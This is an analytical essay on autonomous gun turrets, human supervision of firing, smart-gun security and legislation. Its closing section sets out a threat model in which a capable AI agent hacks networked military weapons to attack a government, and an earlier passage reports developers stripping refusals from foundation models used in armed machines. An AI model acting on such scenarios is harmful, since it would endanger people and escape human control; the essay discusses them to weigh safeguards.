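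Many turrets can work in more than one of these ways. The US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), covers systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because of the word "can", a turret with an automatic mode meets the definition even if its crew never switches that mode on. How the crew operates the turret depends on orders and settings, which an army can change quickly without altering the gun. *Stop Saying "AI"* similarly argues that people can rarely tell from a military AI system alone whether a given use of it is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use matter more.

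### The sentry gun on the Korean border

The SGR-A1, made by the South Korean company Samsung Techwin, is the best-known disputed case. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a fixed robot with low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and a light machine gun with a range of 800 metres. It can spot people two miles away by day and one mile at night. It can issue a spoken warning and recognise some signs of surrender, such as a person dropping a weapon and raising both hands. South Korea reportedly first tested it in 2010 in the demilitarised zone (DMZ) along its northern border.

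Samsung Techwin denied that the robot could fire by itself. In 2007 it told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots "cannot automatically fire". But Velez-Green cites a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, Arkin and several large news organisations that all describe an automatic firing function. He also quotes the leader of Samsung's development team, who said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot".

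Velez-Green takes that remark to imply that the robot could make the decision. This reads a lot into the word "should", which an engineer might equally use to explain why his team had left the function out. The news reports may also have copied one another, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Velez-Green concedes that no outsider can be sure, and adds that neither the company nor the government could easily admit to an automatic mode after the robot's bad press.

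The company's sales material supports its denial, but it describes a model called the SGR-1. Samsung Techwin's brochure, *Samsung SGR Series*, says that the system can track targets automatically, but it describes the optional weapon station as a means of "remote operation", with an operator who provides "suppression" until a strike team arrives. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* links the SGR-1 to the DMZ as well and quotes sales literature that calls it a "remote controlled system". The SGR-1 may be the export name of the border gun or a version with fewer functions, so the brochure can't establish what the SGR-A1 could do.

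More is known about a second South Korean turret, the Super aEgis 2. According to StrategyPage (2020), its maker and the South Korean military tested it extensively in automatic mode, in which its sensors detected people up to three kilometres away. It has many safety features to prevent accidental firing, but the maker will modify most of them if a customer wants software to control the gun. StrategyPage could not say whether one had ever fired on a person in automatic mode. The buyer therefore decides whether a person or software controls firing, possibly years after the engineers finished the design.

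### Bullfrog: fully autonomous, or one button short of it

The Bullfrog, from the American company Allen Control Systems, is a 300-pound turret that aims a standard machine gun at drones. In 2024, after a test in Indiana, the company announced that the Bullfrog could detect, track, identify and defeat a drone "autonomously", Defense and Munitions reported. By July 2026, the company was stressing that a human must give the final confirmation, according to TechSpot.

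Trade reports conflict on whether a human must approve each engagement by the Bullfrog turret. Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which describes supervised firing. The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* says it has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but an operator authorises every engagement, which describes approved firing. Both could be accurate if Sengupta is describing what the turret can do and the blog is describing what its users currently permit.

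It also matters how much firing counts as one "engagement". TechSpot writes that a person authorises each shot, but nobody can do that at 850 rounds a minute, so one press must release at least a burst. At an exercise in California, the Bullfrog destroyed seven drones in one scenario, according to a company announcement carried by Defense and Munitions. This was approved firing if the operator approved each drone in turn. If one press covered the whole group, the software chose the other targets and the operator could at most have stopped it.

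The US military has quickly begun using the turret. Defense One's *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret for maritime platforms* (2025) reported an order from US Special Operations Command. In July 2026 the Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog for a two-vehicle air-defence system that otherwise relies mainly on jamming, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The same article says the Army and Navy already use the turret. Some of that use is testing. Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* describes a $1.5 million Army contract to fit the turret to combat vehicles for trials.

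All of these buyers want the turret for use against drones. But company footage shows it switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and TechSpot saw no software safeguard that would stop it from targeting people. So far, it seems to be limited to drones only because that is what buyers have ordered it for.

### Turrets and ground robots in Ukraine

Accounts also differ on who fires the AI turrets that Ukraine uses against Russia's mass drone attacks. One of these turrets, the Sky Sentinel, carries a heavy machine gun. VietTimes' *"Thợ săn bầu trời" Sky Sentinel*, which relayed the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform United24, reported its developers' description in 2025. They said that soldiers only had to position the turret and connect it to radar data, and that it would then detect, track, calculate and open fire, "all automatically". *Tiết lộ siêu vũ khí mới của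 Ukraine*, a Vietnamese article from October 2026 that also draws on United24, says that the operator mainly supervises.

Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* (2026) quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, on a turret from the government's Brave1 technology programme that does involve an operator. He said the system detects and tracks the drone and calculates its path, and the operator "only needs to confirm the kill" with a button. More than ten units were using it by May 2026. Fedorov did not name the turret, so it may not be the Sky Sentinel, or the army may use the Sky Sentinel more cautiously than its developers advertised.

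On 5 October 2026, Ukraine's air force said that such turrets had shot down their first jet-powered drones. A day earlier, President Zelensky had announced that twelve were in place where those drones were most active, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. Results so far come from users and sellers. Soha's *Các đơn vị phòng không bảo vệ Sumy nhận được tháp pháo* reports that a Ukrainian commander credited a Sky Sentinel with shooting down six drones in six engagements, and that a private air-defence firm claims 85% effectiveness. Neither the commander nor the firm says how many drones came within range without being fired at.

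Ukraine's armed ground robots fight Russian infantry, but human pilots steer them and decide whether to fire, according to Il Post's *L'Ucraina sta mettendo migliaia di questi robot da guerra* (2026). One of them, the DevDroid TW 12.7, carries a heavy machine gun and helped hold positions for 45 days, leaving every two days for ammunition and maintenance. A soldier can control it from 15 miles away, and its AI helps it cross rough ground, according to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*. Dagens' *Ukrainian drone takes out an entire Russian position* adds that AI and a ballistic computer help the operator identify and hit targets.

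*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in which two ground robots and three aerial drones killed a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. No Ukrainian soldier was nearby, but operators controlled all five machines, so the firing was remote rather than autonomous.

Reports of machines killing soldiers without a human decision concern drones rather than guns. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* about a test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. This account comes from a single source with an interest in the industry.

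| System | Intended targets | Most automatic mode claimed | Human role reported in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | People | Supervised firing, which its maker denies | Operator fires, according to its maker |
| Super aEgis 2 | People | Supervised firing | No confirmed automatic shot at a person |
| Bullfrog | Drones | Supervised firing | Operator approves each engagement |
| Sky Sentinel | Drones | Fires with no gunner | Operator mainly supervises |
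| Brave1 turret | Drones | Approved firing | Operator confirms by button |
| DevDroid TW 12.7 | People, vehicles, positions | Remote firing with aiming help | Operator fires |

### Three and a half seconds

Supervised firing relies on the supervised stop, which gives a human real power only if there is time to use it. Suppose a sentry gun guards a fenced military site and its software wrongly classifies a maintenance worker as an attacker. The times below are invented but plausible for an alert supervisor.

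| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Software classes the worker as an attacker |
| 0.3 | An alert and a picture reach the supervisor |
| 2.8 | The supervisor realises that it is a mistake |
| 3.3 | The supervisor presses the stop button |
| 3.5 | The gun receives the command and stops |

The supervisor can save the worker only if the whole human chain, which takes 3.5 seconds here, finishes before the gun fires its first round. If the gun waits five seconds after detection, the stop arrives with 1.5 seconds to spare. If it waits 1.5 seconds, it fires for two seconds before the stop takes effect. At 850 rounds a minute, Sengupta's figure for the Bullfrog's smallest gun, that is about 28 rounds.

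Velez-Green, who favours such guns in some places, accepts that a stop might not save the first people the gun wrongly engages, because the operator would be unlikely to foresee the mistake. But he writes that it would prevent mass casualties. In the example, that is true if the next person in view is more than 3.5 seconds away.

The three seconds allowed for understanding and pressing the button are not an overestimate. Kogler's soldiers took about that long to identify and fire at a target, even though they knew one was about to pop up. A supervisor may have watched an empty fence for six hours. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand, and they began to miss more of them within the first half-hour. An alarm helps by signalling when to look, but the supervisor, who was thinking about something else a moment earlier,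 must then make a judgement.

One supervisor may also oversee several guns. The SGR-A1's operators could monitor a number of robots from a base in Seoul or elsewhere, according to Velez-Green. Suppose four guns raise an alert at once and the supervisor deals with them in turn, taking three seconds for each. The guns receive their stop commands after 3.5, 6.5, 9.5 and 12.5 seconds. If each gun waits five seconds before firing, only the first stops in time. Velez-Green argues against requiring approval on the grounds that several systems are hard to control at once, so attackers could overwhelm the operators and get past the guns. But an overwhelmed supervisor can't stop the guns either, so guns that don't need approval would fire unchecked.

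### When the power to stop is nominal

A long enough wait does not help if the supervisor cannot tell that the software is wrong. If the screen shows a red box marked "attacker" around a dark shape, and the software drew the box from the same dark picture, the supervisor can only agree or guess. People who approve proposed shots have this problem too, and Holbrook's experiments suggest that many of them would agree. The supervisor needs information the gun did not use, such as the view from a second camera, a list of workers on the site or a radio call.

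The stop command must also reach the gun. Velez-Green distinguishes a "soft kill", a stop signal sent by wire or radio, from a "hard kill", a switch on the machine itself. An enemy can jam a radio signal. The switch needs no signal, but someone must reach it, and running 30 metres to a gun that is firing by mistake takes at least five seconds and is dangerous. A designer can instead make the gun hold its fire whenever it loses contact with the supervisor. An enemy could then stop the gun by jamming the signal, so an army might prefer the more dangerous default of letting it keep firing without contact.

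Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect human supervision to weaken even when the technology works. They argue that people who use an automated system continuously come to trust it gradually, until they hand over responsibility and turn their attention elsewhere. Each success also creates pressure to automate more of the work, so the human becomes a supervisor and finally a "killswitch operator". They advise designers to assume that once people hand over any control, they hand over all of it. They base their argument on accidents and earlier research and did not measure operators' behavior, so they give no rate at which this happens.

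People can still make a real decision earlier. Feldman and colleagues explain that on ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior crew reviews the coming mission and prepares sets of rules for automatic and semi-automatic behaviour, which the captain can then activate. The board has days to think, while a supervisor has only seconds, but it can't look at the particular aircraft or person that later appears.

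How much the choice between approved and supervised firing matters depends on what usually sets off the alert. Suppose the same software and operator are used in two places, with the same delays, and the operator answers too late in 20% of cases and correctly in the rest. Over a city under attack, 95 of 100 alerts might be enemy drones and five something harmless. Late answers would then let 19 drones through under approved firing, while under supervised firing the gun would shoot at one harmless object. At a fence where five of 100 alerts are attackers, approved firing would let one attacker through, while supervised firing would shoot at 19 people who should have been left alone.

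### A rifle that takes spoken orders

In most of these systems the AI recognises and tracks objects, but an engineer who posts videos as STS 3D connected a language model to a gun. Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* describes a rifle on a motorised mount the size of a washing machine. In one clip the engineer tells ChatGPT that they are under attack from the front left and front right and asks it to "respond accordingly". The mount swings to both sides almost immediately, the rifle fires what appear to be blanks, and a cheerful voice offers further help.

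The clip shows something more limited than Tangermann suggests when he presents it as a step towards rifles that fire at will. The engineer himself supplied the threat and both directions, and nothing in the description indicates that the system looked for a target. It is unclear how he linked OpenAI's software to the motors. The model may only have turned his sentence into movements and a command to fire. If so, the device is close to a remotely fired rifle that is triggered by a sentence instead of a button.

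A spoken order is much less precise than a button, though. "Respond accordingly" does not specify how many shots to fire, at what height, or when to finish. "Front left" could be measured from the speaker or from the gun. To halt the rifle by voice, a person would have to get the microphone to pick up "stop" over the gunfire, then wait for the software to interpret it. A spoken order therefore leaves part of the decision to the model, even when the speaker doesn't intend it to.

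OpenAI told Tangermann's magazine, Futurism, that it had identified the violation before the magazine asked and had told the developer to stop. It also cut off his access. Its rules bar customers from using its software to build or operate weapons, or to automate certain systems that could put people in danger. Withdrawing access can end a project that depends on the company's servers, but here it came after the rifle had fired on video, and it would have been far too slow to stop any particular shot.

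A model could instead refuse the order to fire, which would act as a context lock. Accepting an order to shoot a bystander would be a missed lock, and refusing a soldier under attack would be a false lock. The refusal rate for violent commands measures only missed locks. The model in the STS 3D clip evidently didn't refuse, but a refusal rate can't be calculated from a single demonstration chosen by the person who made it.

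Military developers have a reason to remove refusals from AI models. Another TechSpot article covers Scout AI, an American company that connects the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (foundation models) to armed machines. The article warns that developers may strip out the models' built-in constraints, and that models trained on general data can behave unpredictably. The company's chief technology officer, Collin Otis, says the software operates under defined rules of engagement and has safeguards in line with American defence protocols and the Geneva Conventions. Rules written for the mission would probably suit a soldier better than a chatbot's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, but their value would depend on how well the model can tell when they apply.

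### When automatic guns go wrong

In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla. A computer could aim the gun, so some early reports suggested that its software was at fault. The military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, so the accident is poor evidence that computers misidentify people, although writers on killer robots often cite it. It does show that an operator supervising a fast gun may be unable to stop it in time, because there is almost no time to react once the barrel has swung the wrong way. A stop command that only tells the software to cease firing might also fail if the fault is mechanical, as it was when a loose screw let FN's locked pistol fire.

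Feldman and colleagues also mention deaths in Iraq, where American Patriot missiles hit friendly forces, and name the operators' trust in the system as a contributing factor. Those operators had a chance to intervene, which is the safeguard that supervised firing offers.

In Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine shoots down Russian jet drones with robotic turrets for first time*, Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said of the new turrets that artificial intelligence "has eliminated human error". He was talking about aim, and the claim is reasonable there, but a turret can still aim at the wrong thing. The Sky Sentinel must first tell drones from birds, according to *Tiết lộ siêu vũ khí mới của Ukraine*. A human still decides where to put it, what it may shoot at and what lies behind the target.

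### The case for letting the gun fire

Speed is the best reason to leave the human out. In Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI*, Ihnat gave the Sky Sentinel's range as about one kilometre. The gun's developers say it can hit targets flying at 800 km/h. A target at that speed covers the kilometre in 4.5 seconds. If a human took 3.5 seconds to approve the shot, the gun would have one second left to fire. An older propeller drone, flying at under 200 km/h, takes at least 18 seconds, so waiting for approval would use at most a fifth of the time.

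The calculation assumes that nobody knew about the drone until it came into range. If radar picks up the jet drone five kilometres away, the operator has about 18 seconds to approve the target before the gun can hit it, and can do so without delaying the shot. But jet drones often fly too high for a machine gun until they dive, and Ukrainian crews say they have seconds to react, compared with minutes for propeller drones. The case for autonomous firing is therefore strong where the warning is short, and much weaker where radar gives the operator enough time to decide.

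People also can't aim well enough at these speeds. If a bullet needs 1.5 seconds to travel a kilometre, a drone crossing at 800 km/h moves about 330 metres before the bullet arrives, so the gunner must aim that far ahead of it. In *Ukraine Is Using AI-Controlled Machine Guns to Shoot Down Jet-Powered Drones*, austereaero calls this a prediction problem, which computers solve more consistently than people. That justifies letting software aim and choose when to fire, as a timed release does, but not letting it choose the target.

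Several other benefits that supporters list are also available when a human approves or fires every burst. One is the low cost of bullets. Allen Control Systems claims that shooting down a drone can cost as little as $10, while Military Times puts some interceptor missiles at about $4 million and the Iranian drones they shoot down at about $35,000. Robots also keep soldiers out of danger, and the DevDroid can hold a position that usually needs three to six soldiers, according to Fakti.bg's *Robots dont bleed*. Autonomous firing saves the seconds it takes to ask a human, handles more targets than the operators can, and continues when the radio link fails.

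Supporters also argue that a machine has no fear. According to Stilwell in We Are The Mighty, a Samsung Techwin spokesman said that human sentries fall asleep and lose concentration, whereas the company's robots would not be afraid of attackers. Velez-Green adds exhaustion, low morale and the thirst for revenge. These are real causes of wrongful killing. Human judgement in poor conditions is also a low standard for a machine to beat. Without an aid, soldiers in Kogler's study fired on 46% of the friendly targets they saw, even though nobody was shooting at them. But a remote operator is also out of danger and has less reason to panic. To show that autonomy itself saves lives, supporters would have to compare the machine with a remote operator rather than with a frightened sentry.

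Velez-Green's larger argument is that autonomous border guns can deter war. Critics fear that armed robots make war easier to wage for the side that owns them and therefore more likely. He replies that a fixed gun on a border can't invade anyone, and that a defence which reacts instantly makes an attack less likely to succeed. That is plausible for a stationary gun with a short range, the condition he sets, but harder to apply to a Bullfrog mounted on a naval drone that can travel more than 1,400 kilometres, a combination described in UNN's *American engineers integrated the autonomous Bullfrog turret onto the Ukrainian Magura V7*. His own example also presents a difficulty, because an automatic mode deters North Korea only if North Korea believes it exists, and Samsung Techwin has said publicly that it doesn't.

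### The case against

The most practical objection to autonomous firing is that the weapon may misidentify its target. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that robotic sensors could not distinguish combatants from civilians, and that Samsung's engineers had programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. He defended this rule on the grounds that the zone is so heavily fortified that civilians do not enter it, and that most North Korean refugees leave through China. Better cameras and models have since made it easier to recognise a person or a rifle, but they do not show why someone is crossing a border.

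Some refugees do come through the zone, and they have good reason to run towards the gun. The robot's surrender test would suit a soldier better than them, since an unarmed refugee has no weapon to drop. Innocent people can also turn up unexpectedly in a place assumed to be empty of them. StrategyPage mentions a few incidents in which people got into the prohibited zone around exported Super aEgis 2 guns. If software had been allowed to fire on anyone it detected, those people could have been killed.

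Guns that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a harmless light aircraft flies over twelve gunners, each of whom would wrongly fire at it one time in ten. All twelve will almost never fire together, and someone is likely to shout after the first burst. Twelve turrets with the same software and a similar view will probably all fire or all hold fire. The average number of mistakes may be the same, but the worst case is much worse. The error also recurs until somebody notices it and changes the software, and more guns may enter service in the meantime. Feldman and colleagues recommend using several different models for this reason, and because an enemy who learned to fool a shared model could defeat every gun that used it.

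Better software would not remove the objection that nobody judges the person who is shot. In remote firing, an operator sees that person on a screen and can decide not to kill, even when the rules permit the shot, because the person may be lost, wounded or about to surrender. In supervised firing, the gun applies a rule written earlier and fires unless a human objects. Supporters can answer that a remote operator with hundreds of alerts gives each person very little thought, and that the victims of a careless human are no better off. That is an argument for giving operators fewer guns and more time, though it also has some force against the view that pressing a button proves the operator used judgement.

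None of this matters much when the target is a drone with nobody on board. The gun may still hit a crewed aircraft by mistake, and its falling bullets may hit people, but an army can reduce both risks by restricting the turret to certain directions, heights and hours. The case for firing quickly is also strongest against drones. It is much weaker when the same turret is aimed at people on the ground, because a person walks only about seven metres in the five seconds a supervisor might need to decide.

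## Who else gains control over a computerised gun?

When software helps decide whether a gun fires, anyone who can change that software or the information it receives has some control over the gun. The maker writes the rules and may change them through updates, and a state can order the maker to adopt particular rules. If the gun depends on a network, whoever runs the network can disconnect the gun. A hacker may be able to do anything the others can. The table shows how much control each party could have if the gun had the necessary connection.

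| Party | Advisory gun | Locking gun | Autonomous gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Changes or silences the warnings | Makes the lock stricter or looser | Changes what counts as a target |
| State | Requires certain warnings | Requires a lock, or a stricter rule | Sets or lifts limits on targets |
| Network operator | Cuts off advice that comes from a server | Disarms the holder, if the gun needs permission from the network | Cuts off the supervisor's stop command |
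| Intruder | Sends false warnings or false reassurance | Disarms the holder, or lets a prohibited shot through | Chooses targets and starts firing |

An outsider who gains control of an advisory gun cannot block or fire a shot, because the holder can ignore the gun's advice. False reassurance could still lead to a death, since Holbrook's experiments suggest that an unsure holder would often act on it.

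A locking gun fires only when the holder pulls the trigger and the computer has unlocked it. Someone who keeps the gun locked disarms the holder, and someone who keeps it unlocked turns it back into an ordinary gun, which would endanger a family that had stopped putting it away because they trusted the lock. Even then, the gun doesn't fire until somebody pulls the trigger. An autonomous gun fires when its computer signals it to, unless there is a stop command, so an intruder who controls that signal and blocks the stop command can shoot people with nobody near the gun.

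This difference between locks and autonomous guns partly depends on the hardware. Kai Kloepfer told a Massachusetts commission that Biofire's electronically fired pistol has no separate lock that a thief could remove to get an ordinary gun (*Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer*, 2025). The Maryland Handgun Roster Board worries that someone who tampered with the electronics could defeat the lock or even make the pistol fire automatically, releasing many shots with one trigger pull. A designer can at least stop software from firing the gun without a trigger pull by making the trigger itself complete the firing circuit.

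Members of the Maryland Handgun Roster Board asked Biofire for outside tests of how well its software and hardware resist intrusion. The company could not or would not provide any, according to the board's *Twenty-Fourth Annual Report on the Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025). Buyers therefore have to rely on the company's own claims about security, as they do about reliability.

Someone in the same house can also gain control. Biofire's pistol accepts up to five users, and only the owner can add or remove them. If a couple share a pistol and the husband manages it, he can remove his wife's access at any time, and she may not find out until she needs the gun. With an ordinary pistol, he would have to hide it or take it away to stop her from using it.

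### Security failures in guns on sale

In 2015 the security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger showed that they could interfere with the computer in a TrackingPoint rifle. They could make a shot hit something beside the point the shooter had tagged, or keep the rifle from firing. They could not make it fire, because somebody still had to pull the trigger.

John McHale, the company's founder, promised a software update and planned to post it to customers on USB drives. He also argued that the shooter remained responsible for pointing the rifle in a safe direction. That argument is fair on an empty range but weaker if a bystander is next to the target, because the shooter relies on the computer to calculate where the round will go.

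Two years later, a researcher who uses the name Plore defeated the lock on the Armatix iP1 and fired the pistol without its owner's watch (a missed lock). He also showed that an outsider could stop it from firing for its owner (a false lock).

Smoking Gun's *The Rise of Smart Guns* reports that hackers bypassed the security of Armatix's iP1 and that the company filed for bankruptcy in 2015. By 2025 the Maryland board found that the company's website was gone. A reader of The Truth About Guns wrote that he has 140-year-old guns that work as well as ever. A gun with software could last as long mechanically, but its owner can't count on anyone being there to fix a security flaw discovered after 20 years.

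### A gun that nobody can reach, or one that somebody can repair

The makers of the two biometric pistols on sale have chosen to limit their own control over the guns. According to Biometric Update, Lodestar stresses that the LNK9 does not rely on cloud authentication (permission from a remote server) or remote disabling. Kloepfer testified that Biofire's pistol has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, GPS or other radio, and that nobody can access it remotely.

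Owners of Lodestar's gun add or remove users and change settings through a phone app that connects over Bluetooth, according to Women's Outdoor News (2026). Even if the company has no means of disabling a customer's gun, somebody who took over the owner's phone might be able to change who can fire it, if they were within Bluetooth range of the gun.

Blocking remote access to a gun also prevents its maker from repairing it remotely. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 locking pistols and discovers a fault that locks out 200 of the owners. With a remote update, the maker could help all 200 overnight. Otherwise, those owners would have to send their guns back or install a correction themselves, and some would never hear about it. But a malicious or badly tested update could lock out all 10,000 owners at once, doing as much harm as 50 such faults if the lockouts lasted equally long.

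That average may be all that matters for households, since 10,000 families do not all face burglars on the same night. An army also has to worry about timing, because an enemy who could lock the army's rifles would do so at the start of an attack, when every soldier needed one.

Some designs fall between the two extremes. TrackingPoint planned to send updates by post on USB drives, which would have let it correct the software without remote access to anyone's rifle. A gun can also check each update for the maker's digital signature. This blocks an intruder who lacks the maker's secret key, but not the maker itself or a state that orders the maker to sign something. Requiring the owner's consent as well would protect the owner from both. But a context lock is meant to restrain the owner, who would be unlikely to install an update that blocked more shots.

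The patented gun that speaks in a persona shows how a designer can divide these powers. Whoever ran its remote language model could change what the gun told its holder, or silence it, and would receive a description of the holder's inferred state, but switching off the server would not lock the gun. The patented gun that needs approval from a remote device gives outsiders far more control, because anyone who controls that device or can interrupt the connection can keep the gun locked.

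Keeping the maker out entirely can create problems after the sale. Biofire says it does not hold the keys that encrypt its customers' fingerprints and faces. The Massachusetts commission found that if an owner dies without having authorised anyone else, nobody can use the gun again. Police investigators could not test-fire a locked Biofire pistol found at a crime scene, and the Maryland board pointed out that if the company gave them a bypass, it would be admitting that the lock can be bypassed. A bypass that needed the company's own equipment would be safer than a code shared among thousands of police departments, but either would let outsiders bypass the lock, which the owner cannot do.

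Remote disabling also has a legitimate use. When a court orders a violent husband to give up his guns, police have to collect them, and he may hide one. Sending a message to disable the gun would be faster and wouldn't require an officer to go to his door. But someone who misused this power could also disable his wife's gun.

### New Jersey's mandate and its replacement

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 would have banned the sale of ordinary handguns in the state three years after personalised ones became available. According to The Truth About Guns, a sale anywhere in the United States could have started the three-year period.

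That gave opponents of the ban a reason to stop smart guns from being sold anywhere in the country. When dealers in California and Maryland tried to sell the Armatix iP1 in 2014, gun-rights activists organised against them, and the Maryland dealer backed out after receiving death threats. Loretta Weinberg, a sponsor of the law, offered to seek its repeal if the NRA agreed not to obstruct the technology. Later that year New Jersey's attorney general found that the iP1 did not qualify under the law, and the ban never took effect.

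Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that the law "froze" the field by angering gun owners and scaring off investors. The Maryland board sees some support for this view in its own reports, because the technology revived around when New Jersey repealed the ban. The law's supporters also came to agree. When the New Jersey Assembly Democrats announced the replacement, they quoted their colleague Gordon Johnson, who said the ban had "in effect, restricted consumer access" to personalised handguns.

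The law probably discouraged makers, but it wasn't the only obstacle. According to Smoking Gun, gun advocates had already boycotted Colt in 1997, and a boycott in 2000 almost bankrupted Smith & Wesson after it promised the Clinton administration it would develop smart guns. Smith & Wesson kept working on them until 2005, three years after New Jersey passed its law. Prototypes were also failing in tests. Kloepfer founded Biofire in 2016, three years before the repeal, and by then smartphones had made fingerprint sensors cheap and familiar.

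Governor Phil Murphy signed the replacement in July 2019. It lets dealers keep selling ordinary guns and creates a commission to set standards and keep a list of approved personalised handguns. Under *Availability of personalized handguns for purchase; posting of roster; inspections* (2023), a section of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, every licensed dealer must offer at least one listed gun within 60 days of the first listing, and must also display the list.

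According to Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a gun can be listed by the state only if it has a permanent feature that "cannot be deactivated" and makes it "reasonably resistant" to being fired by anyone unauthorised. Even the owner therefore can't switch off a listed gun's lock, but the state accepts that a determined person may defeat it.

The new law started slowly. According to NRA-ILA (2023), the NRA's lobbying arm, the commission first met in 2022 and approved its performance standards in June 2023. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's undated web page, *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, refers to the first listing as a future event. In April 2025 Kloepfer said that Biofire had not submitted its pistol and never would, because a listing would require every gun shop in the state to stock it.

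His refusal shows that a maker can also hold power over a state. *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* explains that the commission evaluates guns submitted to it. The duty to stock one therefore has no effect as long as no maker applies. Lodestar, which has since launched its own pistol, could bring the duty into effect by applying successfully.

### Massachusetts chooses a tax break

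A 2024 Massachusetts law set up the Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology to examine the cost and effects of requiring personalised guns. Its 13 members included legislators, police officers and a representative of the gun industry. The commission discussed a mandate but did not recommend one, according to its *Final Report* (2025).

Kloepfer's testimony seems to have carried weight. He called any mandate a de facto gun ban, even though it would have made people buy smart guns, which his company sells. Biofire made one model, designed for home defence, and could not have supplied a whole state. He also had a commercial reason to oppose mandates, since some of his customers would boycott a company that supported them.

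The commission recommended exempting personalised guns from sales tax for five years and studying how many people bought them. Members voted ten to two for a simple exemption and seven to five for a version that required buyers to trade in an ordinary gun, with one abstention each time. The trade-in version would do more for safety, because a household that buys a personalised gun and keeps its old pistol still has a gun that a child can fire.

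Either exemption would be a weak incentive, because at the state's 6.25% sales tax it would take about $94 off a $1,499 pistol. Kloepfer told the commission that a personalised gun costs four times as much to make as an ordinary one.

McGuigan represented the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, on the commission. In *Even 'Smart Gun' Maker Knows Mandates Are a Dumb Idea* (2025), he wrote that the association does not oppose the technology but opposes all mandates, including New Jersey's current rule that dealers must stock a listed gun. In July he voted for the simple exemption and against the trade-in.

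### Could a government switch everyone's guns off?

Many gun owners fear that other people could gain control of their smart guns. The NRA has claimed that smart guns may collect data on their owners, and that others could track the guns by GPS or deactivate them remotely. One commenter on The Truth About Guns predicted that the government would order manufacturers to build in a back door, make smart guns compulsory and then "shut them all down".

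Other readers replied that a chip with no connection can't receive a remote command, which is true if the gun really has no radio. To disable 10,000 such guns, a government would have to find and collect them, as it would with ordinary guns. If the guns were networked, it might only need to give the maker one order.

The present designs do not rule out a future law requiring a radio in new guns, which the more worried readers expect. They have some grounds for suspicion, since New Jersey once planned to ban the alternatives to computerised guns. But neither New Jersey's current law nor the Massachusetts proposal involves remote disabling. An owner can't tell by looking at a pistol whether it has a hidden radio, so the most useful reply would be for an independent laboratory to inspect the hardware and publish its findings in full.

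Safety advocates tend to respond by pointing to the lives at stake. Smoking Gun cites unintentional shootings by children, gun thefts and the more than 3,100 young people who die by firearm suicide each year. Those are good reasons to want a lock, but they don't address the fear that others will control it. Smoking Gun even suggests that police smart guns could save more lives if they tracked their location and recorded whether they had been fired. That may be sensible for a gun that belongs to a police department, but a private owner could read it as confirmation of the NRA's warning.

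Kloepfer's reply is more direct, because he offers a gun without the feature that people fear. As a result, he cannot disable a stolen gun or correct a fault remotely. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a lock that only recognises its owner, since the rule is simple and seldom needs to change. A context lock could hardly avoid regular updates, because it would need new maps, new laws and better recognition software for as long as people used it. Its owners would therefore have more reason to worry about who sent the updates.

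### Would banning networked weapons contain a malicious AI?

An intruder who took control of military weapons could fire them as well as disarm their users. One blog post, *If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour*, proposes outlawing weapons that people can fire over a network, and considers an intruder that is itself an AI. It supposes that AI agents come to surpass humans at planning and hacking. Such an agent might want to attack a parliament, either because somebody instructed it to or because the attack served another of its goals. If military bases were full of remotely controlled drones and artillery, the agent could hack into them and use them. If only people on the spot could fire the weapons, it would have to persuade those people, and a pilot would hopefully refuse to bomb their own government.

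One proposal is a treaty that bans both remote-controlled and autonomous weapons and treats them as equally dangerous, because a capable AI could hack either. The fallback is for armies to keep fewer remote weapons, arm them by hand, and make the most destructive ones the hardest to operate remotely.

Arming by hand is the most practical of these ideas. It adds a condition M, that a person at the weapon has armed it, so an autonomous gun would fire if M and A and not S. M would have to be a physical switch that no software can move. If an army owned 1,000 networked guns and kept 50 armed at a time, an intruder could then fire at most 50 of them. The rule would protect least against misuse of guns that must stay armed at all times, such as the turrets that defend Ukrainian cities.

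If an autonomous gun has no radio, an outside AI could not take it over during a battle. But that AI might have altered the gun's software earlier, in the factory or during maintenance, and it could still try to mislead the gun's cameras. The gun's own AI might also behave in ways its designers never intended, even without an intruder. And without a radio, nobody could stop the gun from a distance.

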